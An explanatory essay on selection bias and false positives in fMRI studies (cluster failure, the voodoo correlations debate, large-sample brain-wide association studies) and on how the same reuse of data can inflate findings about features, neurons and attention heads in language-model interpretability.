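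Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2016), in *Cluster failure*, tested the calculation on real brain scans from 499 healthy people who were resting, with no task. They made up the timing of a task and searched for responses to it using the three main software packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI. In some analyses they tested whether a random group of people responded to the imaginary task, and in others whether two random groups responded differently. Since nobody had done the task, they counted any significant cluster as a false positive. They ran 3 million group analyses, and the share with at least one significant cluster is an estimate of the familywise error rate, which should have been 5%.

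The voxel-by-voxel tests had acceptable error rates, which were if anything too low. The cluster tests had error rates that were too high, and far too high at the looser cluster-defining threshold. The typical ranges in the table come from the AFNI maintainers' later reading of the original results.

| Test, with a familywise error rate set at 5% | False positives found |
|---|---|
| Single voxels, standard software | At or below 5% |
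| Clusters defined at p < 0.001, standard software | Mostly 5–15% |
| Clusters defined at p < 0.01, standard software | Mostly 20–40%, at worst 70% |
| Clusters, permutation test comparing two groups | About 5% |
| Clusters, permutation test on one group | About 5% in some datasets, up to 40% in others |

The standard software assumed that the similarity between the noise in two voxels falls off with distance along a bell curve. In real scans it falls off more slowly, so distant voxels still share some noise and large clusters of noise are more common than the formula predicts. The software also wrongly assumed that noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. A cluster-defining threshold of p < 0.01 lets clusters grow large enough to reach the distances where the assumed curve is least accurate. This resembles the problem of the wrong baseline, because researchers were comparing their clusters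 with assumed noise that formed too few large clusters.

The permutation test avoids the formula. To compare two groups of 20 people, the software shuffles who belongs to which group, recomputes the map and records the size of the largest cluster. It repeats this thousands of times, then sets the threshold at the cluster size that only 5% of shuffles reach. The "cooking" labels in the invented neuron example were shuffled in the same way, but here each label belongs to an entire brain image. Because the images stay intact, the test preserves whatever spatial structure the noise has.

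### The dispute over how much it mattered

The original significance statement of *Cluster failure* said that its results called into question some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole fMRI literature, and the press repeated the number. Thomas Nichols, one of the three researchers, wrote that he regretted the number and tried to work out a better one in a post reproduced in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016).

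He began with about 40,000 papers. Surveys suggested that 80% of them contained original data, 59% of those papers corrected for multiple tests, 79% of the corrected ones used clusters, and 24% of those defined the clusters at p = 0.01 or looser. Multiplying these gives about 3,600 papers with the worst problem. He stressed that the samples behind the percentages were fragile. The journal at first declined to publish a correction, saying the issue was one of interpretation, not fact, but later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and limits the concern to weakly significant results.

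Nichols also calculated that about 13,000 papers with original data had used no correction at all, though this figure got less attention. Some of those papers may have tested only a few regions, but on these figures the mistake the salmon illustrated affected over three times as many papers as the flaw in the cluster formula.

Most of the error came from the assumptions about noise, although much of the press coverage blamed a software bug. The researchers had found the bug, which was about 15 years old, while looking into AFNI's high error rates. In their example, fixing it lowered the false-positive rate from 31.0% to 27.1% at the looser threshold and from 11.5% to 8.6% at the stricter one.

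The same journal published several replies in 2017. Brown and Behrmann, in *Controversy in statistical analysis of functional magnetic resonance imaging data*, thought that the overstatement and the headlines had cast doubt on fMRI as a technique. Cox, Chen and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, called the conclusions "unnecessarily alarmist". They objected to the prominence of the 70% figure, which was the highest result and came from one dataset and one combination of settings. They also pointed out that the researchers' own permutation method had reached 40%. Eklund and his co-authors conceded that quoting the maximum had given too pessimistic a picture. Cox's group had by then repeated some of the simulations, found inflated rates too, and added a permutation test to AFNI.

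Before a group analysis, software resamples every brain to a common grid. In a commentary on *Cluster failure*, Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) objected that the results of random field theory depend heavily on how fine this grid is. The paper had used only voxels 2 mm on each side.

Other critics doubted that the imaginary tasks were a fair test, because everyone in a group had been given the same timing and real resting brain activity might have happened to follow it. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) responded with new analyses that compared two imaginary tasks and, in one version, gave each person a different random timing, but the false-positive rates did not fall.

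The critics were partly right about the resting scans, however. The permutation test for a single group had failed mainly on data from Oulu in Finland, and maps of the false clusters suggested that the source was a large vein along the top of the brain. The signal there varied with the timing of the imaginary tasks in several people, so some of the "false positives" were consistent effects of blood flow. Comparing two groups cancels out an artefact that both share. Eklund and colleagues brought the error rate for single groups down to about 5% by using two-sided tests and removing such artefacts with a program that they had to retrain for the Oulu scans. The standard FSL cluster test still failed after the same cleaning.

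### How to read an affected paper

The flaw matters a great deal for a study with a p-value just under 0.05, but little for one with a very strong effect. To look for the dividing line, Kessler, Angstadt and Sripada reanalysed real task data with a permutation method and checked which clusters that had passed the old correction would also survive at a false discovery rate of 5%. Nearly all the clusters defined at p < 0.001 survived. Of those defined at p < 0.01, only the ones with a corrected p-value below 0.00001 survived consistently.

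Eklund and his co-authors welcomed the guidance but doubted that the cut-off would carry over to studies with different software, scanners or numbers of people. Their 2018 paper also shows why a moderately small p-value is less reassuring than it looks. If a test is sound, tightening the familywise threshold from 5% to 1% removes four fifths of the false positives. In 18,000 analyses of single groups with the standard cluster test, this change removed only about 31%, because the formula is least accurate for the rarest events.

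By 2018 they had revised their estimate to about 2,500 affected papers out of 23,000. For most of these papers, nobody can say whether the results would survive reanalysis, because the researchers did not share their data or even their complete statistical maps.

### Seventy teams, one dataset

The corrections above apply to the tests within one analysis. Researchers also have to choose how to align the fMRI images, how much to smooth them, how to model the task and which threshold to use, and often several options are defensible.

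Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020), in *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, measured how much these choices matter. They gave 70 teams scans of 108 people who had performed a task about decisions under risk. Each team answered nine yes-or-no questions about whether a particular brain region was significantly active in relation to a particular feature of the task, according to *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*, which reuses the results. The teams could start from the raw scans or from a version the organisers had already prepared.

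No two teams analysed the data in the same way, and their yes-or-no answers varied considerably. The teams also submitted the statistical maps they had produced before applying the final threshold, and these agreed much more closely than the answers did. Even teams whose maps were highly correlated sometimes reached opposite conclusions. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues combined the maps across teams and found significant activity that the individual answers had obscured.

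Two highly correlated maps can give opposite answers because correlation ignores differences in scale that can move a value across the threshold. Suppose one team's noise estimate is slightly larger than another's, so that each of its t-statistics is 0.9 times the other team's. The two maps have a correlation of 1. But if the highest value in the region is 3.3 on one map, it is 2.97 on the other, so with a threshold of 3.1 one team reports activity and the other reports none. Much of the disagreement could therefore be about how strong the evidence was, even though the yes-or-no answers make it look like disagreement about where the activity was. This would still be a problem for published papers, because they usually report the yes-or-no answer.

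The hypotheses were fixed in advance, so the teams' results differed without anyone hunting for a significant one. In ordinary research, one group can try several analyses and publish the most attractive. If it tries five, each with an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Five analyses of the same scans are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 5%. Correcting for the number of voxels doesn't fix this, because the correction doesn't include the extra tests from unreported analyses.

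Combining the analyses also requires special methods, because an ordinary meta-analysis assumes that its studies are independent, and these 70 analyses all used data from the same 108 people. If those people happened to be unusual, all 70 teams could agree and still be wrong about people in general.

It is also hard to tell from the 70-team study which choices cause the differences, because the teams varied many at once. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) provides a dataset better suited to that question, with the results of 24 typical analyses applied to data from the same 1,080 people. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend that researchers run several analyses of their own data and report them all, so readers can see whether a finding depends on one set of choices.

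## Were the "voodoo correlations" too high to be true?

In 2009 researchers disagreed about a statistic often reported alongside brain maps, the correlation between activity in one region and people's scores on a measure of personality or emotion. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that the other predicts.

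Some of the published correlations were very high. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned 13 people during a game that exposed them to social rejection, and their reported distress correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Sander and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and how strongly the right cuneus, a small brain region, responded to angry speech. If that held for people in general, this one region's response would predict 92% of the variation in proneness to anxiety.

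In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued that many of these correlations were higher than the measurements could support, and that a common way of choosing voxels had produced most of them. The paper first circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

### The reliability ceiling

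If you give people the same questionnaire twice, their scores won't match exactly. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the questionnaire's reliability, and researchers can calculate the reliability of a brain measurement the same way.

Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them. A correlation is the covariance of the two measures divided by the product of their standard deviations. Independent errors don't change the covariance on average, but they make both standard deviations larger. With a reliability of 0.8, real differences between people make up 80% of the variance in the scores and error makes up the rest. The expected result is

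observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Vul and colleagues judged that reliability seldom exceeds 0.8 for personality and emotion scales, or 0.7 for fMRI measurements of single voxels. The fMRI figure is less certain. One study they cite found reliabilities between 0 and 0.76, and another found an average of 0.60 with a range from 0.23 to 0.93. With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, even a perfect true correlation should be measured as √(0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.75 (the paper prints 0.74). They also thought a perfect correlation was far-fetched, since it would mean that a single region accounts for an entire trait.

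Vul et al. went too far in calling correlations above this ceiling "impossibly high". Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies"*, pointed out that the ceiling applies to the correlation in the whole population, and that a small sample can exceed it by chance. They gave the example of an observed correlation of 0.9 in 25 people, which they said is consistent with a true correlation of 0.7. This is too generous, because they used a rough margin of error that is inaccurate for correlations close to 1. By the usual, more accurate calculation, if the true correlation is 0.7, 95% of samples of 25 people will show a correlation between 0.42 and 0.86. With 12 people, the range is 0.21 to 0.91, which includes 0.9, so the objection does apply to the smallest studies.

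Vul and his co-authors accepted the correction in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009). They agreed that the only absolute limit on a sample correlation is 1, but argued that luck was still a poor explanation for so many high values.

### Asking the researchers

To find out where the high values came from, Vul and colleagues collected 55 papers that reported 274 significant correlations between brain activity and a trait. The methods sections were often too brief to show how the researchers had chosen their voxels, so Vul's team emailed them a short multiple-choice survey and got replies for 53 of the papers.

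| Question | Answers (number of papers) |
|---|---|
| Did the reported number come from one voxel or several? | One peak voxel (23), average of several (30) |
| If several, how did you choose them? | Anatomy only (7), activity only (11), both (12) |
| If you used activity, which measure? | Correlation with the trait across people (28), a contrast within each person (10), something else (7) |
| If you used activity, did the reported number come from the same data? | Yes, in every case |

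(The published counts in the third row add up to one fewer than the rows above imply.)

In 28 of the 53 papers, the researchers correlated the trait with activity at every voxel, kept the voxels with high correlations, and reported the correlation in those voxels. Vul and colleagues called this form of circular analysis the nonindependence error.

They then compared the correlations from the two kinds of analysis. In their reply, they counted 78 correlations above 0.74, 66 of them from non-independent analyses. The independent correlations clustered around 0.6. They warned against taking 0.6 as the true strength of the non-independent correlations, because the independent ones had also been selected for size. Journals prefer significant results, and in samples this small a correlation much below 0.5 would often not have been significant.

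### What a threshold does to a correlation

In a study of 16 people with a two-sided threshold of p = 0.001, a correlation must be at least 0.74 to pass. Every voxel that passes will therefore show a correlation near or above the reliability ceiling, whatever its true correlation is. The required correlation falls as the sample grows.

| People scanned | Smallest correlation that passes p < 0.001 |
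|---|---|
| 10 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

A reader who sees a correlation of 0.8 in such a paper can't tell from that number alone whether the true correlation is strong, weak or zero. The general formula for selection bias, adapted to correlations, gives similar observed values for all three when a study has 16 people. A voxel with a true correlation of 0.7 has about a 38% chance of passing the threshold, and its observed correlation will average about 0.81 if it passes. A voxel with a true correlation of 0.3 has only about a 1% chance of passing, but will average about 0.78 if it does. Voxels of pure noise that pass will average about 0.77.

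As with simple effects, averaging the selected voxels makes the problem worse, because it cancels much of their noise but not their chance correlation with the questionnaire scores. Vul and colleagues simulated 1,000 experiments, each with 10,000 voxels of noise and a random "personality" score for each of 10 people. In each experiment, they selected the voxels that correlated positively with the score at p < 0.01 and averaged their activity. The averages correlated very highly with the score. The scatterplot was tidy and had no outliers, like those that papers often include to reassure readers.

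"Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition" illustrates the same selection error with share prices, for readers who don't work with brain scans. It compared the temperature on Adak Island in Alaska with the prices of 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days. It then kept only the instruments with the strongest correlations, which averaged −0.87.

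### Whether there is an effect, and how large it is

A brain map that properly corrects for the number of tests can show that activity somewhere in the brain is correlated with a trait. The correlation coefficient reported with the map appears to measure the strength of that relationship. Selection biases the coefficient, but the test can still be valid. Much of the argument in 2009 came from people defending the test when the criticism was of the coefficient, although the critics had not always distinguished the two.

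Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009), in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo*, defended whole-brain regression, in which researchers calculate a correlation at every voxel, correct the threshold for the number of voxels, and report what passes. Researchers draw their conclusion in that one step, and the scatterplot only describes the result. The survey had asked how researchers made their plots, so Lieberman and his colleagues thought it could not show that the inference was faulty.

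Lieberman had a stake as a co-author of the rejection study, but he was right about the test. Two statisticians, Lindquist and Gelman (2009), found the argument compelling in *Correlations and Multiple Comparisons in Functional Imaging*. (Lindquist disclosed that he collaborates with Wager.) They added that the correlation reported after such a test would still be "radically inflated". The survey was enough to identify this problem, since it established that researchers in 28 papers had taken the reported correlation from voxels chosen for their high correlations.

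Nichols and Poline thought the paper made two familiar points, that imaging studies must correct for multiple tests and that researchers should describe their methods better, along with a lot of alarmist rhetoric. They considered the noise simulation and the stock-market example irrelevant to papers with a proper correction, because most or all of the voxels that survive correction have a real correlation. This answers the charge that the effects don't exist, but the reported correlations can still be too high, because a voxel with a true correlation of 0.3 can survive correction and show 0.78. Nichols and Poline accepted that such values are not comparable with ordinary correlations in psychology. They thought readers had a responsibility to know that, as geneticists do when they look at plots of hundreds of thousands of uncorrected p-values.

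Vul and colleagues found several researchers in the literature who had treated the numbers as more than description. Eisenberger, Lieberman and Satpute had compared a non-independent brain correlation with an ordinary questionnaire correlation, and concluded that brain activity explained nearly five times as much of the variance (74% against 16%). Another researcher had called his results "insanely strong" in a university press release.

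The defence of the test assumes that the correction was adequate, but some of the papers had used the rule of thumb that Bennett and colleagues also criticised (p < 0.005 and at least ten adjoining voxels), based on a misread table. The table was for clusters in a single two-dimensional slice, and the researchers had applied it to a three-dimensional volume with more smoothing. On this basis, the rejection study claimed a false-positive probability below one in a million per voxel. Vul and colleagues calculated that it would have needed clusters of at least 41 voxels to keep the familywise error rate below 5%. They said that most of the literature did not contain this mistake.

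A biased correlation can also lead researchers to claim an effect that doesn't exist. Takahashi and colleagues studied jealousy about emotional infidelity, and reported that it correlated with activity in the insula at 0.88 in men but −0.03 in women, and with activity in part of the temporal lobe at 0.88 in women but −0.07 in men. These figures are not good evidence that jealousy works differently in the two sexes, because the researchers had picked the insula voxel for its correlation with jealousy in men, and the temporal voxel for its correlation in women. Each comparison set an inflated correlation against an unbiased one, so it would show a difference even if men and women were the same. A corrected whole-brain test might support the claim that the insula is related to jealousy in men, but not the claim that men and women differ.

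### How much inflation?

Lieberman and his co-authors used the data in the Vul paper to estimate the bias at about 0.12, the difference between the average non-independent and independent correlations. They called this bias "rather modest". But the difference is a poor measure of inflation, because the two groups of studies covered different traits and regions, and the independent correlations were probably too high themselves.

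Lieberman and colleagues also argued that noise alone would rarely produce large correlations in typical samples, by which they meant about 18 people, the average in the survey. Vul and colleagues replied that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had an average of 12 people, and none had more than 16.

Lieberman's group also argued that the independent correlations were too low. If researchers choose voxels because everyone responds more to condition A than to B, they tend to get voxels in which people respond alike, which leaves less variation to correlate with a trait. The group calculated that correcting for this would raise the independent correlations by about 0.13, enough to close the gap. Voxels chosen by anatomy shouldn't have this problem, so Vul's group compared correlations in those voxels with correlations in voxels chosen by a contrast. The 95% confidence interval put the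 difference at no more than 0.06, so the proposed correction doesn't seem to fit these studies.

The direct way to measure inflation is to reanalyse a study, using separate data to select the voxels and to estimate the correlation. Vul and his co-authors had heard of only one such reanalysis, in which a correlation of about 0.81 dropped to about 0.56. They called this an overestimate by at least a factor of two, which is right for the share of variance explained (66% against 31%), but the correlation was too high by a factor of about 1.4. We can't tell from one case how much the correlations in the other papers were inflated.

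In their reply, Vul's group also conceded that a properly corrected whole-brain analysis is a legitimate way to find regions with a nonzero correlation, and that their own noise simulations may have suggested otherwise. The online version of their chart had left out 54 correlations, and they made all the corrections that Lieberman's group proposed except for 35 correlations from one paper, whose relevance they disputed. They also dropped "voodoo" from the title, which the blogger Neuroskeptic (2009), in *The Voodoo Strikes Back*, counted as a victory for the critics. All the commentators who addressed the central statistical claim, including Lieberman's group, agreed that correlations selected in this way are too high.

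The error is much older than brain imaging. In 1950 the psychologist Edward Cureton chose test items by how well they predicted an outcome, then used the same data to measure how well the test worked. The test appeared to work very well even though the outcome data were random, and Cureton dismissed figures obtained this way as "Baloney!"

### Small samples and strict thresholds

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were too high but thought the main cause was the combination of small samples and strict thresholds, not what Vul's team had blamed. He also thought the inflation was probably worse than they feared.

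Yarkoni's example has no circular selection. A researcher defines ten regions from anatomy, scans 20 people, and tests each region at p < 0.005, which corrects for the ten tests. A correlation has to reach 0.6 to pass. If the true correlation is 0.4 in every region, each has a 13% chance of passing, and on average 1.3 of the ten will be significant. In his simulation, the significant correlations averaged 0.69. With a true correlation of 0.3 and a threshold of p < 0.001, they averaged 0.73.

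The researcher in this example can avoid the inflation by reporting all ten correlations, which would average about 0.4. So the disagreement with Vul is smaller than it looks. In both accounts, the reader sees only the estimates that pass a threshold, and with a small sample that threshold is far above the true correlation. Testing the chosen region on new data gives an unbiased estimate if the researcher reports the result whatever it is. A larger sample lowers the threshold. Vul and colleagues confirmed that the larger correlations in their survey came from the smaller studies, about equally for independent and non-independent analyses. But they argued that searching thousands of voxels makes the problem worse than running independent tests one at a time.

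In one pair of studies, the correlation was much weaker in the larger sample. With 14 people, Gray and Braver found correlations of −0.63 to −0.84 between a personality trait and activity in the anterior cingulate cortex during a memory task. When Gray and colleagues repeated the work with 53 people, the correlation was −0.28. Yarkoni knew of no fMRI study with 50 or more people that had reported a correlation of 0.8.

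Low power also makes weak, widespread effects look strong and local. Suppose neuroticism has a correlation of 0.3 with activity in half the brain. Yarkoni expects that a whole-brain study of 20 people would find no more than a couple of small regions, with correlations of about 0.75 to 0.80. The researchers would then report a "neuroticism region", although neuroticism also correlates with activity elsewhere, too weakly for the study to detect.

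Lindquist and Gelman suggested replacing the thresholds with a multilevel model, which estimates all the voxels together. It pulls each estimate towards the overall average, and pulls the noisy ones further. In a simplified version, suppose the true correlations average zero across the brain with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a study of 16 people measures each one with a standard error of 0.25. The model would reduce an observed 0.8 to

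0.8 × 0.1² / (0.1² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.11

They admitted that a realistic model would be hard to build, because measurements at different voxels are not independent. The answer also depends on how much the true correlations vary, which nobody knew in 2009.

### The correlations in large samples

Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, measured correlations between the brain and psychological traits in three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. Their two main brain measures were the thickness of the cortex and resting-state connectivity, which is how closely activity in two regions rises and falls together while a person rests. In the dataset they relied on most, they correlated these with 41 other measures, including tests of cognitive ability and questionnaires about mental health.

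After strict quality control, 3,928 children remained in that dataset. Among about 11 million correlations, the median size was 0.01. The largest 1% were above 0.06, and the largest that replicated in separate data was 0.16. With 25 people, close to the median size of a neuroimaging study, 99% of estimates would fall within 0.52 of the true value. A study that small could easily find a strong correlation where almost none exists, or get the direction of a correlation wrong.

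Unreliable measurement is not the main reason the correlations were so small. Reliability was 0.90 for the cognitive test and above 0.96 for cortical thickness, so the observed correlations could have been as high as about 0.93.

Small correlations need large samples. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n, where n is the number of people. For an 80% chance of reaching p < 0.05, the true correlation has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero, 1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 more so that most samples land above it. Therefore

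n ≈ (2.8 / r)² ≈ 8 / r²

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 takes about 30 people, but detecting one of 0.06 takes about 2,200. Marek and colleagues give the same figure. With a Bonferroni correction for all their tests, they needed 9,500 people.

When they split the children into two halves of 1,964, only 25% of the correlations significant at p < 0.05 in one half were also significant in the other. For samples under 500, the figure was about 5%. Stricter thresholds made replication less likely. They prevent false positives, but they also reject more of the real effects and inflate the estimates of those that pass. This is Yarkoni's argument, now supported by estimates of the true effect sizes.

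These results make it very unlikely that correlations of 0.8 or 0.9 between single brain measures and traits are common. They don't show what the true correlation was in any one of the 2009 papers, most of which used tasks designed to provoke an emotion. In the nearest comparison, Marek and colleagues correlated 86 task contrasts with 39 behavioural measures in one of the adult datasets and found correlations about as small as those for resting-state connectivity.

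They limited their conclusion to studies of ordinary differences between people. Studies that compare conditions within one person, or that examine a lesion or a treatment, often find larger effects and can work with small samples. Twenty-five people are enough to produce an accurate average map of a group's brain organisation.

Most of the published objections concern which studies need thousands of people. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argued that multivariate models, which predict a trait from the pattern across many regions together, do not necessarily need that many. (BWAS stands for brain-wide association studies, and Wager had also replied to Vul.) Marek's own results partly support this. The best multivariate prediction of one kind of intelligence correlated with the real scores at 0.39 in new data, against 0.16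 for the best single connection. But on average the multivariate correlations fell from 0.46 in the data used to build the models to 0.17 in new data, even with about 2,000 people. Marek's group published a response on the same day as Spisak's paper, and Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, have since argued that researchers can also improve replication through study design.

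Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025), in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*, questioned how Marek and colleagues estimated how often small studies go wrong. Marek and colleagues drew random subsamples from the full dataset and checked whether they gave the same answer as the full dataset. Because the two share people, an accidental correlation in the full dataset tends to reappear in the subsamples and can count as a successful detection. The 25% replication rate doesn't have this problem, because it came from comparing separate halves with no people in common.

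## Where does the same error enter the search for features, neurons and heads?

In brain imaging, errors arise when researchers use the same scans for selection and testing. In interpretability, the shared data are usually prompts, the texts that researchers give to a model. A model computes the same activations every time it reads the same prompt, so it has nothing like scanner noise, but chance still affects which prompts the researcher collects. A feature can be more active on 50 particular angry messages than on 50 calm ones even if anger makes no difference to it in general.

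### Five chances to reuse the same prompts

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model represents anger in messages from customers, and has collected 50 angry and 50 calm ones. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, and there is a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for every layer. The study might go like this:

1. To choose a layer, the researcher trains a probe for anger on each one and continues with the most accurate. If no layer carried any information about anger, the accuracies would scatter around 50%, with a standard error of about 5 points for 100 messages. The best of 32 independent layers would average about 60%. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real figure would be lower, but still above 50%.
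2. Within that layer, the researcher ranks the features by how well they separate angry from calm messages and keeps the best one, much as an fMRI researcher picks voxels by a contrast.
3. To name the feature, the researcher reads the messages on which it is most active. If these come from the same 100 messages, most will be angry, because a feature that was high on the angry messages is what the ranking looked for.
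4. The researcher switches off each of the 1,024 heads in turn, measures how much less likely the model becomes to apologise, and keeps the ten heads with the largest effect. If no head had any effect on average, the ten largest would still average about 2.7 standard errors.
5. The researcher switches off all ten heads together and reports the drop in apologies on the same messages. If the heads' effects are independent and add up, this drop will be more than eight standard errors from zero, with nothing real behind it.

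Holding out some messages for the last step helps only if no earlier step has used them, as the fMRI decoding example with odd and even runs showed.

The choice of layer can affect a result even when chance plays no part. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) studied concept activation vectors in image models. To get a vector for "striped", researchers train a linear classifier to tell a layer's activations on striped images from its activations on random images, and use the direction that separates the two sets. They then move the activations slightly in that direction and count how often the model becomes more confident in a label, such as "zebra" for images of zebras. The paper found that vectors for the same concept in different layers have different effects on the output. A result from the best layer may therefore hold for that layer but not for the model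 as a whole. In a skin cancer example, changing which images served as examples without the concept also changed what the vector meant.

### The best of 16,384 noise features

In the ranking step, the researcher divides each feature's difference between the angry and calm averages by the standard deviation within each group. If all 16,384 features are independent, normally distributed noise, this standardized difference has a standard error of √(2/50), or 0.2.

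About 16 features (16,384 × 0.001) will pass a one-sided test at p < 0.001. The highest of 16,384 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 4, so the highest-scoring feature will show a standardized difference of about 4 × 0.2 = 0.8. Psychologists conventionally call that a large effect, but the feature's expected difference on new messages is zero.

The best feature would also be easy to name, since about eight of the ten messages that activate it most strongly would be angry. The sum of the 16 features that passed would sort the 100 messages into angry and calm with about 91% accuracy, but it would do no better than chance on new messages.

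A Bonferroni correction would raise the threshold to about 0.9, which the best noise feature would rarely reach. But real features that passed it would still look stronger than they are, as in the dispute over brain correlations.

Collecting more prompts shrinks the problem quickly. The last column of the table covers a hypothetical case where one feature among the noise is real, with a true standardized difference of 0.3.

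| Prompts per class | Standard error | Best noise feature | Noise features ranked above the real one, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 2,400 |
| 500 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0 |

Using more prompts reduces only the false positives that arise by chance. If angry messages tend to be longer than calm ones, a feature that tracks length will separate the two sets however many messages there are, and a large sample will make the mistaken conclusion that it tracks anger look more certain.

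Real SAE features are neither normally distributed nor independent, and most of them are exactly zero on most texts. Suppose each of the 16,384 features is active on a random 1% of messages. To reach p < 0.001 in an exact test, a feature would have to be active on at least ten of the 100 messages, and if it were active on exactly ten, all ten would have to be angry. Features this rare would practically never meet that condition, so a significance test would give far fewer than 16 false positives. But if a researcher simply looked for features that are active on one kind of text and not the other, about 140 would look perfectly selective, because they would be active on three or more angry messages and on no calm ones.

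Large dictionaries also contain groups of features that are active on nearly the same texts, so their false positives come in clusters, as they did among the salmon's voxels. In an extreme case, the noise would again be normally distributed, but the features would form 1,024 groups of 16 identical features. The best difference would then fall to about 0.65, and about a third of searches would find nothing at p < 0.001. The other searches would find whole groups. A reader might count 16 features that all seem to respond to anger as 16 pieces of evidence instead of one.

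Correlated prompts do more harm than correlated features. The 50 messages of each kind may contain little more information than five if the researcher made them by filling different names into five templates. The standard error would then be √(2/5), or 0.63, and the best noise feature would reach 2.5 or more. Testing on held-out messages from the same templates wouldn't reveal the problem.

### One neuron with three meanings

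A name based on a neuron's strongest examples can be wrong even when chance plays no part. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed this early on in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They collected 624,712 sentences from four datasets: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. For each dataset, they looked at the ten sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron in the last layer.

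The Quora sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences began with a date and described an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have had a clear name for the neuron.

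To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the strongest examples for a neuron, the strongest examples for a random direction (a random mixture of all the neurons in the layer), or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from, but not whether they were strongest examples or a random draw.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
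|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Drawn at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Across the four sources, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each source occupies its own region, distinct enough that a linear classifier can tell most of the sources apart, and similar sentences lie close together within a region. The sentences farthest along any direction in one region therefore tend to be near each other and alike, but the same direction picks out a different group of neighbouring sentences in another source's region.

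Some directions did have a more general meaning. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single source, this was true of 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs. For 7.4% of pairs, it was true in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets.

The description of neuron 221 would probably have held up on new Quora questions, because the pattern was real in that kind of text. Extending it to all text would have been a different mistake from double dipping, and checking for it requires sentences from other sources. The random directions also show a baseline problem. If a random mixture of neurons gives a clear pattern as often as a single neuron does, the pattern is no evidence that the neuron is a special unit of meaning.

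### Testing a description beyond the strongest examples

Ten sentences are about 0.006% of the Quora set, so a description based on them leaves nearly all of the neuron's behaviour unexamined. Researchers now often have one language model write a description of a feature and another use that description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The meaning of the resulting score depends on how they choose those texts.

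Suppose a researcher describes a feature after reading texts from the top 1% of its activations. The description fits 95% of the texts in that range, but only 20% of the other texts that activate the feature. A test on new texts from the top 1% would give a score of 95%, although the description fits only about 21% of all the texts that activate the feature. The score is too high because the researcher picked the new texts by the same rule as the original examples. A good test also needs texts on which the feature is inactive. If a supposed "legal language" feature is active on a few contracts and inactive on most, a test that uses only texts that activate it will miss most of the contracts.

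*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a stricter procedure. A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to reproduce what one part of a layer computes. The researchers did nine blind case studies of randomly chosen features from the ninth of 12 layers in GPT-2 small. They used the connections between features to work out what each chosen feature should respond to, before looking at any text that activated it. For one feature, they predicted that it would respond to semicolons in bracketed academic citations. They worked blind because a researcher who has seen the examples can drop the explanations that don't fit, and will then overrate the method. Nine cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but because the features were chosen at random, they weren't picked for being easy to explain.

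In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched SAE features from image models to human-labelled concepts, then altered specific attributes and tested whether the matched features responded accordingly. This test matters because a search for the best match among thousands of features will always return one. Larger dictionaries sometimes did worse on the test. Selection could explain this, since more features give more chances of a lucky match, but a larger dictionary may also spread one concept over several features.

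A description that holds on ordinary text can still fail on text designed to break it. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* that, in most of the situations they tried, tiny changes to the input could manipulate the concepts an SAE appeared to detect while hardly affecting the language model's own activations.

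### Localizers in brains and in language models

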